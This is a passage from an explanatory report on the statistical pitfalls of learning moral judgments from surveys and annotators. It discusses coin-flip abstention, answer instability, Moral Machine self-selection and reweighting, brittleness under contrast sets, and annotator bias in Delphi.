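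An option to abstain reveals how many people decline to choose, but not why. McElfresh and colleagues tried to infer the reason from which questions a person declines. In their models, the person gives each possible answer a score and chooses it with a probability proportional to exp(score). If people flip coins because the patients are nearly equal, the score for A is u_A − u_B, the score for B is u_B − u_A, and the coin has a constant score λ:

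P(flip a coin) = exp(λ) / (exp(λ) + exp(u_A − u_B) + exp(u_B − u_A))

With a utility difference of 0.7 and a λ of 1, someone choosing between patients A and B would flip a coin 52% of the time, choose A 39% of the time and choose B 9% of the time. Without the coin, they might reconsider until they settled on a patient, in which case they would choose A 80% of the time. Or they might pick at random whenever they wanted the coin, in which case they would choose A 65% of the time. The same values can therefore produce quite different answers when the person has to choose a patient.

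The other models replace nearness with a different reason for indecision. In a second study, participants answered 40 random comparisons each. McElfresh and colleagues fitted every model to half of each person's answers and tested it on the other half. These are the results for the 106 people who flipped a coin at least once:

| A person flips a coin when | People this model predicted best |
|---|---|
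| The patients are almost equally deserving | 29 |
| One patient is much more deserving | 11 |
| Neither patient is deserving enough | 8 |
| Both patients are very deserving | 22 |
| Neither patient is better on every feature | 0 |

A neural network made the best predictions for another 30 people, and simpler models did for the remaining six. Near-ties therefore do not seem to explain everyone's indecision. But the models were fitted to only 20 answers per person, so the evidence about any individual is weak. All five models gave a typical test answer a probability between 39% and 44%. The second row is also hard to interpret, as the researchers acknowledge, because it describes people who become indecisive when the choice should be easy.

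A person's reason for choosing a coin flip affects how a system should use that answer. Someone who sees two patients as equal would probably accept either one, but someone who sees both as very deserving may object to ranking them and consider a lottery the only fair method. A forced choice records both people as favouring one patient. This effect is systematic because people who aren't offered a coin flip tend to favour the same patient, so collecting more forced choices would reproduce that tendency.

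### The same question on another day

People also change their answers when the options and wording stay the same. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* measured how often this happens in two studies of kidney allocation, with up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session contained 60 comparisons, six of which appeared in every session. The researchers swapped the positions of the patients and reordered the features to make the repeats harder to recognize. In the larger study, they analysed the 52 of 82 participants who had answered at least 300 questions.

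People gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on three easy comparisons, where almost everyone agreed, and 86% to 88% of the time on three controversial ones. Only five of the 52 people answered all six comparisons the same way every time. The rates on controversial comparisons fall within the range that Keswani and colleagues found in their larger kidney survey. They also resemble results from an earlier study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in which 8% to 20% of participants changed their minds about whether to sacrifice some people to save others.

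Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason people changed their answers. On one controversial comparison, they averaged 13.7 seconds when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they kept to it. After each choice, a window asked them to confirm it, and they went back less than 2% of the time. Answers changed most when a logistic model fitted to the participant's choices gave the two patients similar scores. This makes a person's values harder to learn, because close comparisons reveal the most about how the person trades one feature against another.

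If the changes are random slips, asking one person the same question many times will reveal their usual answer, but asking many people once will give a result biased toward an even split. Suppose 80% of a population usually favours patient A, and everyone departs from their usual answer 14% of the time. A survey that asks each person once will find that about 72% favour A (0.8 × 0.86 + 0.2 × 0.14), no matter how many people take part. If the researchers asked everyone on five different days and used each person's most common answer, they would get about 79%.

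Some changes may reflect new ways of deciding rather than slips. To test this, the researchers fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. The predictions matched on about 80% of pairs for two models of the same person, compared with 73% for models of two different people. For a simulated participant who always followed one fixed rule, they matched on 89%. Fitting each model to so few answers could therefore account for more than half of the mismatch between models of the same real person.

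The researchers interpret the remaining gap as evidence that people change how they decide, but the invented participant never made random mistakes, so people's random mistakes could also explain the gap.

Interviews provide clearer evidence that people's opinions really change. In the kidney interviews by Keswani and colleagues, four of the 20 participants changed an opinion during a single conversation. One first said that a patient's working hours after the transplant should not matter, then began to use them as a sign of quality of life. If a survey prompts similar reflection in most people, their answers will shift in the same direction, and a larger sample won't cancel the shift. The researcher would have to decide whether the earlier or later answers better represent people's values.

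### Reasoning that a list of weights leaves out

Keswani and colleagues interviewed people to learn what is left out when each feature has a fixed weight. They asked participants to imagine serving on a hospital committee, say which patient features should count, and then explain their choices in three comparisons. Each comparison described the patients by expected years of life gained, number of dependents, obesity, working hours, time on the waiting list and past serious crimes.

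Besides the thresholds and tallies described earlier, participants reasoned in several ways that do not fit a fixed set of weights:

- Some ignored small differences. One participant disregarded a two-year difference in waiting time and decided by years of life instead.
- Some made one feature depend on another. Two participants thought child dependents should count only if the children, or the patient, were young.
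- One gave more weight to waiting time when the patients were similar in other respects.
- Eight decided a difficult comparison by a single feature, after setting the others aside.

A weighted sum can imitate some of this reasoning, but it makes predictable mistakes. Suppose someone cares only whether a patient has any dependents, and having at least one adds 1 to the patient's utility. A survey asks equally often about none against one, none against two, and one against two. Given unlimited answers, a logistic model with a single weight per dependent would settle on a weight of about 0.49:

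| Number of dependents | True chance of choosing the patient with more | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 against 0 | 73% | 62% |
| 2 against 0 | 73% | 73% |
| 2 against 1 | 50% | 62% |
| 4 against 1 | 50% | 81% |

The error is systematic and depends on which comparisons the survey includes. If the survey compared only patients with no dependents to patients with one, the model would learn a weight of 1 and predict a 95% chance of choosing a patient with four dependents over a patient with one.

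The features a survey lists also affect the answers. Eight of the participants used age as a stand-in for how long a patient would live after the transplant. The survey by McElfresh and colleagues listed age but not life expectancy, so some of the weight it found on youth may reflect concern for how long patients would live. A system that used this weight would then favour a young patient with a poor prognosis over an older one who would live longer.

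Background information can affect the weights too. The interviewers told participants that people on dialysis live for 5 to 10 years on average. Four participants then counted waiting time only if it fell in that range. They might have chosen a different threshold after a different briefing, and their answers alone would not show where it came from.

Twenty interviews can show that people reason in these ways but not how common each way is. Participants made only three choices each, and their explanations may not match how they actually decided. The interviews also gave some support to the usual model. When Keswani and colleagues showed participants five descriptions of decision strategies, many said adding up weights was closest to their own, although they could not give exact weights.

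In *Towards machine learning for moral choice analysis in health economics*, Smeele, Chorus and colleagues (2023) reviewed 277 studies and concluded that standard choice models capture only some characteristics of moral decision-making. They argue that people often rely on emotions and rules of thumb, and may treat a patient out of duty even when this reduces the total benefit. They recommend combining choice models with machine learning, which can find patterns that researchers did not specify in advance.

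With enough answers, a flexible model could learn that someone cares only whether a patient has dependents. But it would need comparisons that include larger families to predict confidently how that person would choose between a patient with four dependents and a patient with one. In the second survey by McElfresh and colleagues, no patient had more than two dependents.

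## People and situations missing from the data

A learned model of moral decisions will eventually be applied to people who never answered the survey it was trained on and to cases the survey never described. The model has a coverage gap if people or cases like these are rare or absent in its training data.

### Who answered the Moral Machine

The Moral Machine collected data from self-selected visitors between 23 June 2016 and 20 December 2017, according to Nature Research's *Reporting Summary* (2018), a form that accompanies the experiment. Most of the information about these visitors comes from an optional survey, which the researchers added four months after launch and offered only to people who had finished 13 dilemmas. About 586,000 people aged 15 to 75 filled it in, a quarter of the 2.3 million visitors. The sex, age and education of the rest are unknown.

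| Characteristic | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Sex | About 70% male, 27% to 28% female and 2% other |
| Age | Mostly in their 20s and 30s |
| Education | Mostly college-educated |
| Country | More from the United States, Russia, Canada, Germany and France than from elsewhere |

The website estimated each visitor's country from their internet address, so the last row also includes people who skipped the survey. Among the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, sample sizes range from 101 to 448,125 people. About a hundred other countries and territories had fewer than 100 respondents each, and the researchers left them out of their country comparisons.

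Awad and colleagues argue that their sample resembles the connected, tech-savvy people who are likely to buy driverless cars first. They also consider it less biased than the samples in most psychology experiments. Early buyers are a sensible group to ask about whether the cars will sell, but the cars could also hit pedestrians who have no interest in technology. The survey's dilemmas also include very old and very young people, who hardly took part in the survey.

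The researchers checked whether demographics affected the answers of the 492,921 people whose survey responses they could analyse. For each of the nine preferences, they ran a regression with age, gender, education, income, politics and religion together, because these are correlated. For example, women in the sample tended to be younger. Every effect was below 0.1. Men were 0.06 less inclined than women to spare female characters, and people one standard deviation more religious were 0.09 more inclined to spare humans over pets. The researchers describe the first figure as 0.06 percentage points, but they coded each choice as 0 or 1, so the difference is presumably 6 points. Even then, raising the proportion of men in the sample from 50% to 70% would lower the share who spare women by only about 1.2 points.

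Awad and colleagues also split the sample by each characteristic and found that no preference reversed between groups. Both men and women preferred to spare women, and both younger and older respondents preferred to spare the young. But "older" means the oldest quarter of the sample, which begins well before old age when most respondents are in their 20s and 30s. The split is therefore weak evidence about how people in their seventies feel about being sacrificed for the young.

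Another check compared the full dataset with each visitor's first complete session and with the sessions of people who took the survey. The effects had the same direction and similar sizes in all three. Survey-takers therefore seem to have answered much like other visitors, which makes the missing demographic data less of a concern. The check doesn't show how people who never visited would have answered.

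### Three clusters of countries

Differences between countries were larger. Awad and colleagues described each of the 130 countries by its nine effects, such as the preference for the young. A clustering algorithm then repeatedly merged the countries, or groups of countries, that were most alike. The result was three broad clusters:

| Cluster | Includes | How it differs from the others |
|---|---|---|
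| Western | North America and many European countries | In between on age and social status |
| Eastern | Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia | Weaker preference for the young and for people of high status |
| Southern | Latin America, France and some territories with French influence | Stronger preference for the young, people of high status, women and the fit, and weaker preference for humans over pets |

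The worldwide averages therefore depend on how many visitors came from each country. A model that pools all the answers will tend to overstate the preference for the young among people in the Eastern cluster and understate it in the Southern one. Awad and colleagues consider two alternatives to leaving the answers unweighted. Counting every country equally would give Luxembourg as much influence as India, while weighting countries by population would let the most populous ones dominate. They find all three options defensible and open to criticism. The choice depends on whom the model is for, which can't be determined from the data.

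Before clustering the countries, the researchers converted each effect into a z-score by subtracting the average across countries and dividing by the standard deviation. This removes any error that is the same in every country. If the young, male, online visitors in every country overstated its preference for sparing the young by ten points, the z-scores and clusters would not change.

The same applies to the correlations the researchers offer as evidence that their data are sound. Countries culturally further from the United States, as measured by the World Values Survey, gave answers that differed more from American ones (a correlation of 0.49 across 72 countries). More unequal countries more strongly preferred to save people of high status (0.41). Pure noise would be unlikely to produce these correlations, but a bias common to all countries would not change them.

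Small samples also add random error. If 101 people each answer two dilemmas about age, the estimated effect of age in their country has a margin of error of at least 12 percentage points. For the country with 448,125 respondents, the margin is below 0.2 points. Neither margin includes error from self-selection.

### How much a self-selected sample is worth

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for that error. Let R be 1 for everyone in the population who answered and 0 for everyone else. Let G be a person's answer, 1 for option A and 0 for option B, and let f be the fraction of the population who answered. The sample average equals the population average of R × G, divided by f. Subtracting the population average of G leaves the covariance of R and G, divided by f. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations,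 and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)), so:

sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation between responding and the answer, and σ is the standard deviation of the answers across the population. The formula follows from algebra alone, so it holds however people came to be in the sample. It does assume that the recorded answers are the ones people really hold, which is doubtful for moral dilemmas because question wording affects how people answer.

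Under random sampling, ρ is close to zero, with a typical size of about 1/√N in a population of N people. Self-selection offers no such guarantee. Suppose the 2.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine stand for 5 billion adults who are evenly split between A and B, and suppose ρ is 0.005. These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured the correlation. Then f is 0.00046, √((1 − f)/f) is about 46.6, and σ is 0.5, so the error is:

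0.005 × 46.6 × 0.5 ≈ 0.117

The survey would find 61.7% support for an option that half the population favours. The usual margin of error for 2.3 million answers is less than 0.07 percentage points, so the researchers would be very confident in a figure that is almost 12 percentage points too high.

The formula also gives the size of the random sample that would have the same typical error:

equivalent random sample ≈ f / ((1 − f) × ρ²)

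With the numbers above, this comes to about 18 people.

Meng took a correlation of this size from a large survey before the 2016 US presidential election, in which the correlation between responding and planning to vote for Donald Trump was about −0.005. At that level, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400. In the Moral Machine example, the same number of answers is only as accurate as a random sample of 18, because the population is about 22 times larger. Meng calls this the Law of Large Populations. If the correlation stays fixed, the error relative to that of a random sample grows with the square root of the population size.

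It is not obvious that the correlation would stay fixed, though. In the election, −0.005 means that Trump supporters were roughly 10% less likely to respond than other voters. Among 5 billion adults, of whom only one in 2,200 visited the site, 0.005 means that supporters of A were 61% more likely to visit than supporters of B. This is much stronger self-selection. With an evenly split population, the results for weaker self-selection are:

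| Supporters of A are more likely to visit by | Correlation ρ | Error, in percentage points | Equivalent random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 0.005 | 11.7 | 18 |
| 10% | 0.001 | 2.4 | 440 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.25 | 40,000 |

If self-selection were as strong as in the election, the Moral Machine would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400 people, whatever the size of the world's population. The figure of 18 is therefore probably too pessimistic for most questions, but even a 1% difference in the tendency to visit reduces the effective sample size by more than 98%. A random sample of 1,000 adults would do better than the Moral Machine whenever supporters of one option were at least 7% more likely to visit. Real surveys of 1,000 people also have refusals and some self-selection, but Meng points out that their wide margins of error offer some protection, because a wide interval around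 a slightly wrong estimate may still contain the truth.

The correlation between taking part and holding particular views also differs from question to question. People who like fast, game-like websites may hold ordinary views about saving more lives but unusual ones about swerving, so a sample could estimate one moral weight well and another poorly.

No analysis of the sample can reveal ρ, because everyone in it responded. Pollsters learn it after an election by comparing their estimate with the count. Moral questions have no such count, so the nearest substitute is a survey with a better sample, such as Bigman and Gray's. When that survey offered only two options, its results resembled the Moral Machine's, which is decent evidence against severe self-selection in the United States and the United Kingdom. But the survey's participants had also volunteered for an online study, and the comparison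 covers neither the Eastern nor the Southern cluster.

### Reweighting the answers

Post-stratification is the usual way to correct an unbalanced sample. The researcher divides respondents into groups and weights each answer by the group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. In the invented survey from the beginning, the two groups are equally large, and 80% of the first and 40% of the second would spare the children, but 90% of the answers came from the first group. Each answer from the first group therefore gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each answer from the second gets a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. This lowers the estimate from 76% to the correct 60%.

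The correction makes the estimate less precise, because half of it now depends on a tenth of the answers. With 1,000 respondents, the standard error is about 2.5 points, compared with 1.5 for a random sample of the same size. The more serious problem is that the correction can fail while looking as if it had worked. In each row of this table, the true figure is 60%:

| Who answered from the second group | Before reweighting | After reweighting |
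|---|---|---|
| Typical members, 40% of whom would spare the children | 76% | 60% |
| Nobody | 80% | 80% |
| Unusual members, 60% of whom would spare the children | 78% | 70% |
| Very unusual members, 95% of whom would spare the children | 81.5% | 87.5% |

If a group is absent from the data, reweighting has no answers to multiply, and the researcher has to leave the group out or guess its answers. If a group's respondents differ from the rest of the group, reweighting still treats them as representative. This makes the estimate in the last row worse, because the survey's few unusual respondents now represent half the population.

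Meng extended the formula to cover weights. Uneven weights multiply the error by √(1 + CV²/(1 − f)), where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their average. In the example, this factor is 1.67 if the sample is a small part of the population, so the weights reduce the error only if they cut the correlation between responding and the answer to less than 60% of its original size. To make a huge sample as accurate as a random one, the weights would have to cut this correlation to about 1/√N, which Meng considers very unlikely.

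Awad and colleagues tried post-stratification on their American respondents. They divided them into 300 cells by age, gender, income and education (6 × 2 × 5 × 5) and compared the cells with 15 million census records. They dropped the 20 cells that contained no respondents, which held less than 4% of the census records. Reweighting the remaining 280 barely changed most of the nine effects. The five strongest kept their order, and the only clear change was in the weak preference for pedestrians over passengers.

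Reweighting can change an estimate only if demographic groups answer differently, and the demographic effects in this dataset were small. The check therefore shows that the surplus of young, educated men biased the estimates little by itself, but demographic weights could not correct much if something else was wrong. If visitors differ from other people mainly in their interest in technology, or in their willingness to choose between victims at all, census data on age and income will not reveal the difference. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that they make a strong assumption in treating participants as similar to non-participants in the same demographic cell, and they note that the analysis would have to be repeated for 129 other countries.

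A hierarchical Bayesian model could estimate the views of groups with no respondents from the views of similar groups. For example, it could estimate the views of poor, elderly women with graduate degrees from those of other elderly women and other people with graduate degrees. This may be better than leaving the group out. But it assumes that the effects of age, income and education combine in the same way for the missing people as for everyone else, and there are no answers from the missing people to test that assumption.

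### Situations that nobody asked about

The Moral Machine's dilemmas also omit some situations, some of them deliberately. Awad and colleagues never asked respondents to choose between the passengers of two cars, because this would have required a second self-driving car. They also left out any relationship between the respondent and the victims.

The mix of dilemmas can affect the results even when nobody's values change. In the Moral Machine's dilemmas about gender, men always faced women. Suppose 55% of respondents spare the women. Women's groups then survive 55% of the time and men's groups 45%, an effect of 10 percentage points. If an equal number of dilemmas with the same gender on both sides is added, half of the groups in those dilemmas survive whatever people choose. The overall survival rates become 52.5% and 47.5%, and the effect falls to 5 points. The researchers added some such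 dilemmas late in the experiment but kept them out of the main results. They expected that giving these dilemmas equal representation would halve five of the nine effects. Fitted moral weights are less vulnerable to this problem because a gender weight cancels out when both sides have the same gender, but this holds only if people choose by adding up weighted features.

Prediction is harder when a case has a feature that never varied in the training data. Suppose someone's fitted weights put the loss of a child at 1.4 and the loss of three adults at 1.2. A real car would face risks rather than certain outcomes. Swerving might give a child a 20% chance of dying, while staying on course might give three adults a 90% chance of all dying. A designer could multiply each loss by its probability, which gives 0.28 for the child and 1.08 for the adults. The logistic choice rule then puts the chance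 of protecting the adults at 69%. But perhaps this person thinks that nobody should put a child in danger to rescue adults, and ignores the probabilities. In that case, the losses are still 1.4 and 1.2, and the chance of protecting the adults is 45%.

Both rules make the same predictions for every Moral Machine dilemma because every death there is certain, but a short survey about risky outcomes might distinguish between them.

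Extrapolation also causes trouble when a feature did vary, but only within a narrow range. Imagine a kidney survey in which patients have zero, one or two dependents, and suppose it shows that one dependent adds 1 to a patient's utility and two add 1.5. Here are four curves that pass through all three points, with their predictions for a patient with five dependents:

| What happens beyond two dependents | Utility of five dependents | Chance of choosing this patient over one with none |
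|---|---|---|
| A parabola through the three points continues | 0 | 50% |
| Further dependents add nothing | 1.5 | 82% |
| Each dependent adds half as much as the one before | 1.94 | 87% |
| Each further dependent adds 0.5 | 3 | 95% |

All four models fit the survey's answers equally well. A simple model at least has a formula that people can read and object to. A doctor who saw the parabola would notice that it scores five dependents no higher than none. In a neural network, the corresponding assumption is hard to find among thousands of parameters, and it depends on the network's design and how its training happened to go.

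Neither type of model indicates when a case is unlike its training data. Each returns a probability, as it would for an ordinary case, and that probability may be extreme. If utility is linear in a feature, the logistic rule gives probabilities closer to 0 or 1 as that feature grows, so the model's most extreme predictions can be for patients unlike any in the training data. A Bayesian model's output is more cautious because it includes uncertainty about the weights, but that uncertainty covers only the possibilities the model's formula allows. A researcher could fit several different models and look for cases where their predictions differ. The four curves, for example, are identical up to two dependents but 45 points apart at five.

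Tests on held-out answers rarely reveal such failures. Agrawal and colleagues tested their network on new Moral Machine dilemmas, but the same software had generated these by recombining familiar characters. The network's success is good evidence that it can fill in gaps between known cases, but not that it can handle a different kind of case.

### Small edits to familiar stories

Missing cases are harder to identify for models that read text, because changing a few words can turn a familiar story into a new one. *Moral Stories* (2020) presents a dataset for training such models. Each seven-sentence story gives a norm, a situation, what the main character wants, an action that respects the norm, an action that violates it, and the likely consequence of each action. A model reads the story with one of the two actions and classifies that action as moral or immoral. The paper reports an accuracy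 of 99.8%.

Fitzgerald (2024), in *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling*, tested a similar model with contrast sets, which are collections of test cases with small, deliberate edits. Some edits should change the correct answer and others should not, so the results indicate which details the model responds to. The model was a version of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, that had been trained on *Moral Stories*. Fitzgerald edited stories from the first 333 rows of the dataset:

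| Edit | Should the answer change? | Cases | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original test) | | 2,000 | 99.6% |
| Different names or genders | No | 324 | 100% |
| Irrelevant or misleading norm | No | 333 | 98.2% |
| Wording that suggests a verdict | No | 328 | 71.7% |
| Different facts | Yes | 188 | 51.6% |

The edits to the facts could be as short as three to five words. In one story, a child gives cigarettes to her classmates, and the norm is that people shouldn't pressure others to start smoking. Fitzgerald changed the gift to candy cigarettes, which makes it harmless.

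These edits were meant to reverse the correct answer, so a model that ignored them would have repeated its earlier answers and scored close to zero. The model scored 51.6%, so it seems to have changed its answer in about half of the cases. It did worst when Fitzgerald changed only an object, as with the cigarettes, and got 6 of 23 right. It had apparently learned which words usually appear in stories about wrongdoing, but not always why the act was wrong.

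Fitzgerald tested loaded wording by adding phrases such as "behaves morally by" to descriptions of bad actions, without changing what happened. Accuracy was 77% when the wording stated the false verdict outright and 59% when it only implied one. Subtle wording may have lowered accuracy more because it can also suggest different facts. For instance, describing clothes as ones that "could have gone to impoverished children" suggests that someone had a chance to donate them.

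Fitzgerald wrote most of the edits alone and decided what the new answers should be, without a panel to confirm them. Some categories are tiny, with only six cases for minor changes of wording. The 2024 results show that a model can score over 99% on a test and still make frequent mistakes on variants that differ from the test cases by only a few words. However, they describe one small, older model, so they don't measure what current systems can do.

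Fitzgerald recommends training models on more edited cases and having them request missing context before giving a judgment. More edited cases would help with the kinds of change that someone has thought of. Requesting context would help only if the model could detect that a detail was missing, which is difficult when it already gives confident answers without that detail.

Fitzgerald counted an answer as correct if it stayed the same under a misleading norm. But *Moral Stories* defines a moral action as one that respects the stated norm, so a reader who took a new norm seriously might reasonably change the verdict. The model's steadiness when the norm changed may also mean that it paid little attention to the norm. A model like that will have trouble serving a community whose norms are missing from its training data. Kiehne, Kroll and Balke (2022) used the same dataset to study norms that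 depart from the mainstream. They found that language models had a bias of their own and proposed removing bias from the training data so that a model could adapt to the norms of a particular person or group.

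## How annotators' leanings enter the labels

Models that read text usually learn moral judgments from the labels of annotators, people whom researchers recruit to judge cases. In some moral datasets, a few dozen annotators or fewer represent everyone a model might serve. If their judgments differ systematically from that population's, a model trained on their labels learns this annotator bias.

### From a judgment to a training label

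Researchers often recruit annotators through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each annotator reads the instructions and a short description of a case, then picks an answer such as "wrong" or "not wrong". Several annotators usually judge the same case, and the researchers keep the most common answer as its label. Training adjusts the model's parameters so that its outputs match these labels as closely as possible. The model can then produce verdicts on cases that no annotator has seen.

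Leanings can enter as soon as recruitment starts. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, cite research finding that American Mechanical Turk workers are on average younger, better educated and poorer than the US population, and more likely to be white and to be Democrats. Instructions can also influence the labels by specifying whose standards annotators should apply. According to Falk and Lapesa (2025), in *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models*, annotators for two moral datasets were encouraged to follow their intuition, while those for a third had stricter guidelines. Strict guidelines should make the answers more alike, but the labels then depend more on the views of whoever wrote the guidelines.

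### Slips and shared leanings

Majority voting works well against random slips. Suppose everybody considers an act wrong, but each annotator has a 20% chance of clicking the other answer by mistake. A single annotator gives the right label 80% of the time, a majority of three 90%, and a majority of five 94%.

Slips do little harm even when people disagree, provided they are symmetric, meaning that annotators are equally likely to slip in either direction. If a share p of annotators consider an act wrong, and each slips with probability ε, the expected share of "wrong" answers is:

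recorded share = 1/2 + (1 − 2ε) × (p − 1/2)

If 70% of annotators consider the act wrong, the recorded share is 62% when annotators mistakenly record the opposite of their view a fifth of the time, and 54% when they do so two fifths of the time. These mistakes move the share toward 50%, but it stays above 50% as long as annotators make them less than half the time. A larger panel can compensate. With a recorded share of 62%, the majority of 101 annotators would still match the view of the 70% more than 99% of the time.

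Errors in the same direction can reverse a majority label. Suppose 60% of annotators consider an act wrong, but a fifth of all annotators click "not wrong" every time to finish quickly. If these annotators hold the same views as the rest, only 48% of the answers will be "wrong".

A shared leaning can reverse a label without anyone making a mistake. Suppose 60% of younger adults and 35% of older adults think it is wrong to read a teenager's private messages. These figures are invented, as are the following group sizes:

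| | Younger adults | Older adults | Share who answer "wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 40% | 60% | 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 35% = 45% |
| Annotators | 80% | 20% | 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 35% = 55% |

Most of the population would say that reading the messages is not wrong, but most annotators would say that it is. The majority flips once younger adults make up more than 60% of the annotators. Adding annotators from the same pool makes the reversed label more likely:

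| Annotators per case | Chance of the label "wrong", actual pool | Chance of the label "wrong", representative pool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 3 | 57% | 43% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The vote also hides how close the answers were. Once the researchers record the label "wrong", reading a teenager's messages looks the same in the training data as an act that everyone condemns. Keeping the individual votes from a small panel would not help much either, because about one in six three-person panels would unanimously call this act wrong.

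A model trained on many similar acts, each labeled by a panel of three, could still learn that such acts are labeled "wrong" only 57% of the time. But if the system shows just the more likely verdict, it will tell everyone who asks that such an act is wrong, although only 45% of the population agrees.

### Delphi and its annotators

The best-known model of this kind is Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021. Visitors could type in a situation and get a short moral judgment. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgments about everyday situations (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021). Delphi's output was often sensitive to context. It classed killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. On new examples from the Norm Bank, it gave the correct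 judgment 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a general language model.

The Norm Bank combines five existing datasets. Fraser and colleagues collected what their creators had reported about the annotators:

| Dataset | Material | Annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Social-Chem-101 | 292,000 rules of thumb about everyday situations | 89% white, 66% under 40, 80% with some college education |
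| Moral Stories | 12,000 short stories | 77% white, 56% under 40, 89% with some college education |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | Over 40,000 social media posts | 82% white, average age 36 |
| ETHICS | Over 130,000 scenarios, only some of them used for Delphi | No demographic data |
| Scruples | 32,000 anecdotes, and pairs of actions to compare | No demographic data |

The situations are also skewed. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Word on Machine Ethics* that three of the datasets draw largely or entirely on one Reddit forum, where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Reddit's users are younger and more often male than the general population, so both the questions and the answers came from unrepresentative groups.

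Some of Delphi's training labels began as ratings of offensiveness and lewdness, not as moral judgments. Annotators gave these ratings to posts in the Social Bias Inference Corpus, and Jiang and colleagues converted them into "good" or "bad" labels for the act of making the post. The annotators' leanings about what counts as offensive therefore became part of Delphi's training in right and wrong.

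Delphi's accuracy is a poor guide to these leanings because its test examples came from the same collection as its training examples. The researchers also had Mechanical Turk workers rate whether Delphi's written judgments were plausible. According to Talat and colleagues, three workers rated each judgment and the majority decided. If a leaning were common among such workers, they would find Delphi's judgments more plausible when they matched it.

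### Giving Delphi a morality questionnaire

Fraser and colleagues adapted three questionnaires that psychologists use to measure people's moral outlooks to find out which moral principles Delphi had learned. They expected its answers to resemble the views of young, English-speaking North Americans.

Delphi classified each input only as good, bad or discretionary, whereas people answer these questionnaires on a scale. The researchers therefore turned many of the statements into ten prompts each and scored Delphi's answers by how well they fitted the principle. One prompt was "An action can never be wrong if it is a religious tradition." Agreement earned one point for religious values, a neutral answer half a point, and disagreement nothing.

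| Questionnaire | Principles it measures | Delphi's results |
|---|---|---|
| Community, Autonomy and Divinity Scale | Individual rights, duties to a community, religious purity | Autonomy highest, then divinity, then community |
| Moral Foundations Questionnaire | Care, fairness, loyalty, authority, purity | Care and fairness highest, loyalty lowest |
| Oxford Utilitarianism Scale | Equal concern for everyone, and willingness to harm some people for a greater good | Full agreement with equal concern, no agreement with harming people |

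Earlier research had linked this pattern to particular groups. Younger Americans rely mainly on autonomy, liberals tend to value care and fairness over the other three foundations, and Democrats are more likely than Republicans to endorse equal concern for everyone. Fraser and colleagues conclude that Delphi's morality tends to mirror that of young, liberal, highly educated Westerners, who resemble the people who provided most of the labels.

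The match is suggestive but fairly weak evidence that the annotators caused it. Nobody gave the annotators these questionnaires, and none of the five datasets recorded their politics. The claim that they were liberal rests on surveys of other Mechanical Turk workers. The language model underneath Delphi had also learned from a great deal of other text before it was trained on the labels. To isolate the annotators' effect, researchers would have to train the same model on the same situations twice, each time with labels from a different group.

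People across the political spectrum endorse the moral foundations of care and fairness, while fewer people endorse loyalty, authority and purity. A model trained on labels from a representative sample of Americans might therefore rank care and fairness highest too.

Delphi's answers to longer stories only partly fitted the pattern. Fraser and colleagues tested it on five stories about acts that are disgusting but harm nobody, such as a family eating its dog after a car has killed it. People who base their morality mainly on autonomy and harm rarely condemn such acts, but Delphi classed all five as wrong. It also condemned 11 of 16 acts that were merely odd, including a man putting ketchup on his Caesar salad. In an earlier study, 330 people aged 18 to 40 had given such odd acts an average wrongness rating of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 4. Many of Delphi's annotators were in that age range,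 so a model that accurately reproduced their views would probably not have condemned the man for using ketchup.

Some answers depended heavily on wording. Delphi scored 3.5 out of 10 on prompts about religious tradition and 10 out of 10 on prompts about following scripture, although both measure the same religious values. Averaging over many prompts reduces this noise, so the overall rankings are more reliable than any single answer.

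Developers can also change a model's leanings after its first release. An early version of Delphi responded to "Aborting a baby" with "It's murder." Version 1.0.4, which Fraser and colleagues tested, responded with "It's acceptable." In a 2021 Pew Research Center poll, 59% of Americans said abortion should be legal in all or most cases and 39% said it should be illegal in all or most cases. Legality and morality are different questions, but neither of Delphi's answers indicates that people are divided.

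### Whether a crowd can settle a moral question

A representative group of annotators would remove one objection to Delphi, but it would not answer Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022). In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, they argue that crowd judgments are the wrong kind of evidence for a moral verdict, however well researchers choose the crowd.

Talat and colleagues compare Delphi's training with a contest in which visitors guessed the weight of an ox. The average guess was very close to the true weight, which anyone could check with a scale, but there is no such check for a moral question. The average moral judgment often reflects the status quo, such as the prejudice against Roma people that most of the population holds in some parts of Europe. A perfect sample of such a population would produce labels that approve of discrimination. At best, a model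 can reproduce what one population thought at one time, and majorities in the past accepted slavery.

Believing in moral facts is not enough to justify labeling by majority vote. We also need some independent reason to trust the annotators on the question at hand. If each annotator is right more often than not and their mistakes are independent, the majority is more likely to be right than one person alone. For example, if each has a 55% chance of being right, the majority of a panel of 101 is right about 84% of the time. But if a shared prejudice gives each annotator a 55% chance of being wrong, the same calculation makes the majority wrong about 84% of the time.

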